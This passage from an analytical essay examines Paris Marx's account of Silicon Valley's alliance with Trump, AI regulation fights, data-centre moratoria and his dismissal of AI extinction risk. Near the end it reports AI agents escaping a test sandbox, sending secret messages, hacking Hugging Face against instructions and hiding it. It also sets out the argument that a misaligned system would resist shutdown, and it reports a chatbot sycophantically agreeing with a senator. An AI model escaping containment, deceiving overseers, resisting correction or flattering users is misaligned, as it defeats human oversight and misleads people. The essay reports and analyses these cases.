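He made a similar argument in 2025, when he told Nguyen that the computer industry had "deep conservative roots" and that journalists had helped create its liberal image. They wrote about Musk's rockets and electric cars and took little interest in how he treated his workers.

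Silicon Valley's history partly supports Marx. The Intercept (2024) observed that powerful conservatives were there "well before silicon". Santa Clara County, which covers much of the valley, voted Republican in every presidential election from 1972 to 1984, and David Packard, co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, was an influential Republican. In *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants*, González writes that George Gilder, an anti-feminist writer who glorified entrepreneurs, had a following among technology executives in the 1990s. One journalist warned of "technofascism".

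But we cannot infer what particular people believed from their region's history. Thiel fits Marx's account almost perfectly, since he wrote in 2009 that he no longer thought freedom and democracy were compatible. Andreessen fits less well, because he supported Democrats for years, although he backed the Republican Mitt Romney in 2012. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya does not fit at all. In 2016 he said that he would "absolutely" throw someone off his board for donating to Trump, and in June 2024 he sat next to Trump at Sacks's fundraiser. According to Compact, a 2017 survey of 600 members of the technology elite found that only 8 per cent had voted for Trump. A reviewer for LSE (2026) writes that everything changed "suddenly, in the summer of 2024", and that even Thiel and Musk had seemed ambivalent about Trump before then.

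Marx also takes the claim too far. Asked whether a right-wing, anti-democratic philosophy was standard in Silicon Valley, he answered, "I think generally yes", and explained that even its Democrats do not want higher taxes or antitrust cases. But many people who dislike taxes are committed to democracy. He is describing a shared economic interest, for which he has good evidence.

His best evidence comes from the Democratic side. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and member of Microsoft's board, and the investor Vinod Khosla both supported Harris and, Marx warned, wanted her to remove Khan from the FTC if she won. Marx thought Khan had done important work, and complained that Harris's campaign had said only that it had not looked at replacing her. He was also uneasy about two of Harris's advisers: her brother-in-law Tony West, who was Uber's chief legal officer, and David Plouffe, who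 had lobbied for Uber. He still preferred a Democratic government, but expected that the left would have to fight it over the industry's demands.

The warning somewhat weakens Marx's own explanation. If Hoffman and Andreessen both wanted weaker antitrust enforcement, that wish cannot explain why Hoffman chose Harris and Andreessen chose Trump. It is even harder to see why it would draw anyone to Vance, who admired Khan.

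### Rival explanations

Andreessen says a meeting with Biden's officials convinced him to back Trump. By his account, he and Horowitz learned at the White House in May 2024 that the government meant to let only two or three big companies develop AI and to control them closely. When the pair objected that regulating AI might mean banning some mathematics, the officials replied that the government had once classified whole areas of physics and could do so again. In an interview that González quotes, Andreessen recalled that the two men stood in the West Wing car park afterwards and said, "Yep, we're for Trump." He told the podcaster Joe Rogan much the same story, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*.

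If the officials said this, anyone who invests in AI startups had a serious reason to oppose Biden. But as TechCrunch (2024) pointed out, nobody knows how the others in the room remember the conversation. The measures Biden took were also much milder, and his 2023 order on AI did not limit the field to a few firms. Andreessen had been writing against AI regulation since June 2023, and Karpf dates his firm's entry into politics to December of that year, five months before the meeting. The meeting may have decided which candidate he chose, but he was already fighting regulation by then. When he announced his choice in July 2024, he gave the tax as his final straw and put AI second.

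Others blame the Democrats more generally. *How liberals lost tech* (McGillis, 2026) describes a popular view among liberals that the party gave up on markets, expanded antitrust enforcement too far, and drove away socially liberal people with a libertarian temperament. Marx largely agrees with these liberals about what happened. He told Nguyen that Biden's investigations into antitrust and labour practices had put the billionaires on the defensive, and that Musk's hostility seemed to start when the administration promoted General Motors as a maker of electric cars ahead of Tesla, whose workers have no union. But Marx disagrees about who was at fault, because he thinks the industry needed investigating.

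McGillis himself believes the break came earlier. He grants that Andreessen and Horowitz fit the usual explanation, but thinks Thiel's hostility to established institutions is sincere and predates Biden. His evidence includes a January 2020 email in which Thiel wrote of a "broken generational compact" between the old and the young. Andreessen, too, has traced the trouble to about 2013, when he says graduates of elite universities began arriving convinced that capitalism and technology were evil. The journalist Jacob Silverman, a guest on Marx's podcast in July 2024, offers a more economic explanation in his book *Gilded Rage*. As Compact summarises it, years of near-zero interest rates had made investors rich and given them delusions of grandeur, and when rates rose they turned to government for help.

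All these explanations concern a small number of people. In October 2024, Fox Business' *Tech heavyweights and rank-and-file divided on Trump vs Harris* compared what employees of five large technology companies and their families had given to the two campaigns. Harris led by about nine to one at Amazon and by almost forty to one at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Jones (2024), in *Elon Musk’s employees don’t share his politics*, found that even at Musk's three biggest companies, workers gave overwhelmingly to Democrats. The rich were also divided. More than 100 venture capitalists signed a letter for Harris, and she won 71 per cent of the vote in Atherton, perhaps the wealthiest town in the country. Fortune (2024) listed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among the large donors to the fund that Harris took over from Biden. Marx's statement that "the industry has openly embraced the political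 right" would be more accurate if it referred to some of the industry's richest investors.

### Self-interest or conviction?

Most of the evidence so far is consistent with either belief or profit as the motive, because Trump offered these investors policies they believed in and would also profit from. Telling the two motives apart requires cases where the investors' beliefs conflict with their financial interests.

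Andreessen and Horowitz said they feared a government that would restrict powerful AI models. When Trump's government later restricted some, Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* could find no sign that either man regretted his choice. It concludes that they had really wanted access. On their endorsement podcast they complained at length that Biden would not meet them and that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission had ignored at least half a dozen requests, whereas Trump gave them a three-hour dinner. Calacanis, Sacks's fellow podcast host, later gave the same explanation for the anger at Biden, saying that he "didn't return their calls". The two men's silence about the restrictions counts against AI policy as their main reason, but it is weak evidence for any other motive. They may have thought that lower taxes and friendlier crypto rules outweighed the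 AI restrictions, or that it was unwise to criticise a president who punishes critics.

One way to test whether self-interest explains the endorsements is to compare the investments of the venture capitalists who backed Trump with those of the hundred or so who signed for Harris. If it does, Trump's backers should have had much more money in crypto and defence. If the two groups held similar investments, conviction or personal grievance must have made the difference. Old letters and emails would also help, especially any from before 2021, when Biden's regulators had not yet threatened anyone's profits. Thiel has left such a record, and it suggests conviction. The public record on Andreessen and Horowitz suggests that their financial interests mattered more.

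## What has the alliance meant for AI rules, and what does Marx want instead?

In 2024, the investors who backed Trump wanted regulators to leave AI and cryptocurrency startups alone. Clark's *The 'Little Tech Agenda' Becomes a Manifesto for Trump 2.0* reported at the start of January 2025 that Musk, Sacks and Andreessen had in effect taken over much of the hiring for the new administration. Andreessen was spending half his time on the transition, working to undo Biden's rules on cryptocurrency, rein in the Federal Trade Commission and change how the Pentagon awards contracts. Clark did not list AI among these causes, but Trump acted on AI within days of taking office.

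Trump repealed Biden's AI order on his first day in office, ending the main federal effort to oversee powerful models. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to draw up a plan for American dominance in AI, according to *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings.

### The fight over state laws

The repeal did not affect the states, and by the summer of 2025, 45 of the 50 had at least one law on AI. House Republicans' first draft of their budget bill would have banned states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, they later softened the ban so that states enforcing such laws would instead lose certain federal funds. The Senate rejected the idea by 99 votes to 1, as the privacy group EPIC noted in *Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025). Trump signed the budget without it on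 4 July.

This was the alliance's clearest defeat, and Republican voters were probably a major reason for it. The state laws most often ban AI-generated images of child sexual abuse or extend "revenge porn" laws to fake pictures. Georgetown Law's *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan* traces them to Republican voters' distrust of big technology companies. A senator could support Trump and still not want to tell those voters that such laws had to go.

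On 23 July the White House brought back part of the idea in its AI Action Plan, which contains over 90 measures. The plan tells agencies not to send AI funding to states with "burdensome" rules. As Bracewell's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* points out, it also says that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", but states have to guess which of their laws count as prudent. Demand Progress, a campaign group, says in *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ Includes Zombie AI Moratorium* (2025) that the plan was reportedly the work of Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser and a former a16z partner. The plan did not give the industry everything, though. In what Georgetown Law calls a "surprising snub", it ignored whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work without permission.

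In December 2025, Trump targeted the state laws again, this time with an executive order. Gizmodo reports that he justified it on grounds of national and economic security. But a president cannot repeal state laws on his own, so the order depended on the Justice Department winning in court or on Congress passing what the Senate had just rejected.

By the following summer, some in the industry had begun to regret the lack of federal rules. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation, now it wants the rules back*, cites a Politico report that AI executives who had supported deregulation now thought Trump's ad hoc crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed. Andreessen and Horowitz had complained in 2024 that Biden's financial regulators made policy case by case. A government with few written rules for AI can also make policy that way, and companies then have fewer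 rules to cite if they object.

Trump still refused to legislate. In September 2026, while Trump was calling fears of superintelligence a hoax, *Trump's Rabid Refusal to Regulate AI Isn't Even Good for AI* (Aronoff, 2026) argued that his permissiveness hurt AI companies as well as the public. He met technology executives at the White House on 29 September, and *Trump Is Trusting Tech Companies to Self-Police AI. What Could Go Wrong?* (Abramsky, 2026) accused him of ignoring warnings from inside the industry. He then stopped denying the danger, but did not commit to any particular rule. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

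### Independence from American technology

Marx thinks other governments should respond to the alliance by regulating American technology companies much more strictly. In *Reject US Tech. Embrace Digital Sovereignty*, a talk at the re:publica conference in Berlin, Marx (2025) said that Europe had spent years trying to limit these companies' power without angering them or Washington too much. Now that the companies had joined Trump and were attacking European regulation, Marx said, Europe should be far more aggressive. Marx also proposed that Europe and like-minded countries work together to build alternative digital services and the physical infrastructure they run on. The aim is "digital sovereignty", which means that a country controls the digital services it relies on.

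Marx (2026) makes the same case for his own country, Canada, in *Escaping the trap of US tech dependence*. He argues that dependence limits what the Canadian government can decide about its own territory and sends most of the economic gains to the United States. He begins with the sanctions Trump imposed on the International Criminal Court in February 2025, which show how Washington may treat an institution whose decisions it dislikes. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Canada and Europe need to build a firewall against US tech coercion* names Marx among the Canadians who want domestic control of cloud computing, the remote machines on which governments and businesses store data and run software. Politechs' *Alternatives* (2026), a podcast on which he appeared in September, describes his goal as technology that serves people instead of the shareholders of a few American companies.

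Marx's argument about sovereignty is one of his stronger ones because it does not depend on any view of what AI can do. A government that needs a foreign company's consent to run its own email has a problem. But replacing the handful of mostly American firms that Canada and Europe rely on for essential services would take years and a lot of public money. A Canadian cloud would also need data centres, which Marx wants to limit. He could reasonably answer that storing health records takes far less computing power than training AI models.

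### Data centres and the bubble

Marx (2026), in *Hyperscale is out in two weeks!*, calls his new book the first from a major publisher on both the data-centre construction boom and the backlash against it. In Democracy Now!'s *Hyperscale* (2026), an interview from 15 October, he said that companies that wanted to look like climate leaders in 2019 and 2020 had since dropped their targets to pursue generative AI, and that some that could not connect to the electricity grid were building gas plants on site.

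Marx wants construction of new data centres to stop. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium on them. According to Gizmodo, the moratorium would last until Congress required government approval of AI systems before release, protected workers from losing their jobs, shared AI's economic gains with the public, and made sure that data centres neither raised electricity prices nor worsened climate change. In *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*, an article for The Nation, Marx (2026) calls a moratorium "essential" and cites polls in which over 70 per cent of Americans oppose having a data centre near them.

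Daly, in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, thought the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber. By August, though, New York had passed its own moratorium and fourteen other states had considered restrictions, according to The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers*. Technology companies have offered, as a compromise, to build or buy new power supplies for their data centres and pay for grid upgrades. That would help households with their bills, but it would do nothing for the climate if the new supplies burn gas, so Marx's complaint about on-site plants is a good reason not to settle for it.

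Marx also doubts that anyone needs all this capacity. The publicity for *Hyperscale* (Marx, 2026) says the companies are scrambling to meet "dubious market demand". He has long compared AI with cryptocurrency. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* criticises the journalist Casey Newton, who regretted keeping an open mind about crypto before its bubble burst but then assured readers that the sceptics were wrong about AI. In July 2026, Marx wrote that businesses were cutting their spending on AI because it did not pay. The notes to *Too Much Computer* (2026), an October episode of Tech Won’t Save Us in which Ingrid Burrington interviewed him about the book, still refer to the day "the overinflated bubble bursts".

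It had not burst by early December 2026, so anyone who expected a collapse in 2024 was at least two years early. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, which makes it hard to call demand dubious. But Anthropic still made an operating loss that quarter, and it had promised to spend about $895 billion in future, mostly on computing. Many nineteenth-century railway companies went bankrupt despite having plenty of passengers. Marx may yet be right about AI's finances, but he could still be wrong about how useful it is.

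### Marx's quarrel with Sanders

Marx supports the moratorium but dislikes Sanders's reasons for it. In The Nation, he describes a video in which Sanders questioned Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about privacy and democracy. Claude mostly agreed with whatever the questions implied, and Marx took this as a sign that Sanders did not understand the technology. Marx also objects that Sanders repeats AI companies' sales pitch by calling AI almost certainly the most transformational technology in history. Sanders bases policies on that belief, such as a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of large AI companies. Marx prefers Ocasio-Cortez, who has warned about chatbots that feed users' delusions and about the damage a financial crash could do, and has worked to give victims of deepfakes a way to hold the makers to account.

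Sanders then went much further. On 3 September 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar announced a second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The bill would

- permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI;
- pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a way of reviewing models;
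- create a cabinet-level agency to monitor the most capable systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence;
- punish violators with up to 20 years in prison, and companies with a "corporate death penalty";
- commit the United States to seeking international agreements to the same effect.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, uses a surprisingly broad definition of superintelligence. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people use the word for something far beyond human ability. A court might find that the ban covered systems that companies already sell or soon will, depending largely on how it interpreted "broad".

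Democracy Now! advertised its October interview with Marx as including his critique of "Bernie Sanders' AI Bill". The bill was almost certainly the superintelligence ban, because Marx had already endorsed the moratorium and the remarks the programme highlighted are about extinction. He said technology companies want people to believe that AI could decide within ten years to wipe out humanity. He called this "a mix of science fiction and delusion" and "a very effective way to distract from the real harms". Truthout republished the interview as Goodman's *Regulation Should Target AI's Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities* (2026), a headline that states the alternative.

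In the Nation article, Marx warns that people come to depend on chatbots, lose practice at thinking critically and drift away from friends and family, and that some chatbots have coached users towards suicide. He also objects to deepfakes that humiliate people who never agreed to appear in them. His main example in September was the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, in which the attacker killed two relatives, then five students and a teacher at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account over violent conversations, but its leaders decided not to tell the police. The attacker opened a second account and, according to Mother Jones reporting that Marx cites, used it for eight months to help plan the shooting.

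Marx says OpenAI "could have stopped it". Nobody can know what the police would have done with a warning, but the company had seen enough to ban the user, then failed to notice when the same person returned. Dozens of lawsuits have followed, including one from the province. A legal duty to report credible threats would be a natural response. The drawback is that people also tell chatbots about violent thoughts they will never act on, so lawmakers would have to decide how serious a threat must be before a company has to report it.

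Marx also favours antitrust enforcement, as his defence of Lina Khan showed. Enforcement would address the companies' power more directly than rules about what a chatbot may say.

### Is the danger of extinction science fiction?

Marx has held this view for years. In an early issue of his newsletter, he contrasted real uses of AI on workers and citizens with "this bullshit about human-like computers enslaving us". His charge that chief executives are advertising their products does not apply to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google in 2023 and warns about AI without selling it. Marx (2024) instead argues, in *Geoffrey Hinton’s misguided views on AI*, that helping to create AI does not mean Hinton knows where it is going. That is true, but there is at least as much reason to doubt that Marx knows.

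His confidence rests on a view of how the technology works. In The Nation he endorses the writer Ted Chiang's phrase "autocomplete on steroids" and says a chatbot only looks for the parts of its data that best match a query. This was already a poor description, and it is now out of date. On 20 November 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI reported, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Computers have checked every step. No one had written that proof before, so Claude could not have looked it up. Marx also says that OpenAI's researchers admitted in 2025 that chatbots' false statements are "a feature, not a bug". OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper he seems to have in mind, is more hopeful. It blames such errors partly on tests that reward guessing, and points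 out that a model can avoid them by saying it does not know.

A machine that proves theorems is not necessarily dangerous, but Marx misdescribes the danger when he writes of chatbots that "gain sentience and go after their creators", because safety researchers' usual argument does not depend on sentience. Developers train AI systems to pursue goals, but they cannot specify those goals exactly or check what a system has learned. A system with the wrong goal has a reason to resist being changed or switched off, because either would prevent it from reaching that goal. If it is also more capable than the people in charge of it, they may not be able to stop it. A critic can dispute any of these steps, and Marx would have a stronger case if he did.

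Some recent incidents are relevant to the second and third steps. In July 2026, OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment meant to isolate them. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, more than 1,000 agents escaped and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) adds that, despite instructions to stay off the web, they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide it. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that their models had also escaped during testing.

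These agents killed nobody, and their escape does not show that they could have. The left-wing editor Nathan Robinson, quoted in Jacobin, has asked what the mechanism would be, and whether a robot would set up a secret laboratory to make a virus. It is a good question, and part of the answer may be that people would do the laboratory work. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread*, mentions an Anthropic report on criminals and state-backed groups who used its models to design bombs and deadly pathogens. Still, that falls far short of killing everyone. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but that is a personal judgement, and there is no record of past cases to check it against.

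Leigh Phillips's essay in Jacobin takes Marx's side of the argument seriously, granting that Silicon Valley oversold crypto and the metaverse, and that earlier prophecies of doom, from overpopulation to the millennium bug, came to nothing. But Phillips points out that there was a wolf in the story of the boy who cried wolf. Marx can fairly call extinction unproven, but calling it a "delusion" is a much stronger claim, which he has not shown to be true.

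### Do the two kinds of rules compete?

Even if Marx is wrong about extinction, he could be right that talk of it distracts regulators. Others agree with him. Barrett calls the chief executives' warnings a misdirection play, and notes that they talk like passive witnesses to a danger that someone else should prevent. Even a conservative columnist, Bolt (2026), says in *Bernie Sanders’ War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* that Sanders's bill serves the industry's marketing. Hendrix (2026), in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that "we could lose control of the future to AI".

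If the warnings about extinction are meant to keep regulators away, they have not worked on Sanders, who wants to imprison people for building what Altman describes. They also do little to explain why America has so few federal rules on AI's present harms. Trump and his allies in the industry tried hardest to override state laws on deepfakes and similar abuses, and Trump called the extinction risk a hoax. Andreessen isn't spreading alarm about AI either, since he thinks slowing it down amounts to murder.

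The public seems able to worry about both catastrophic risks from AI and its immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested Marx's claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, they showed 10,800 people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. Barrett saw something similar at a meeting with a member of Congress in New Jersey, where his neighbours asked about both data centres and self-improving machines. Neither case shows whether legislators can address both, since they have limited time and can pass only a few laws a year.

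In Congress, the two causes have so far helped each other. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the data-centre moratorium, which Marx calls essential, as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The agency in the superintelligence bill would also supervise the removal of a model's ability to conduct unauthorised cyberattacks, which are a present harm. The causes would conflict if Congress offered a deal in which the largest developers accepted federal safety tests and, in return, states lost the power to enforce their own AI laws. People who fear extinction might accept that deal, but victims of deepfakes would lose the protection of those state laws.
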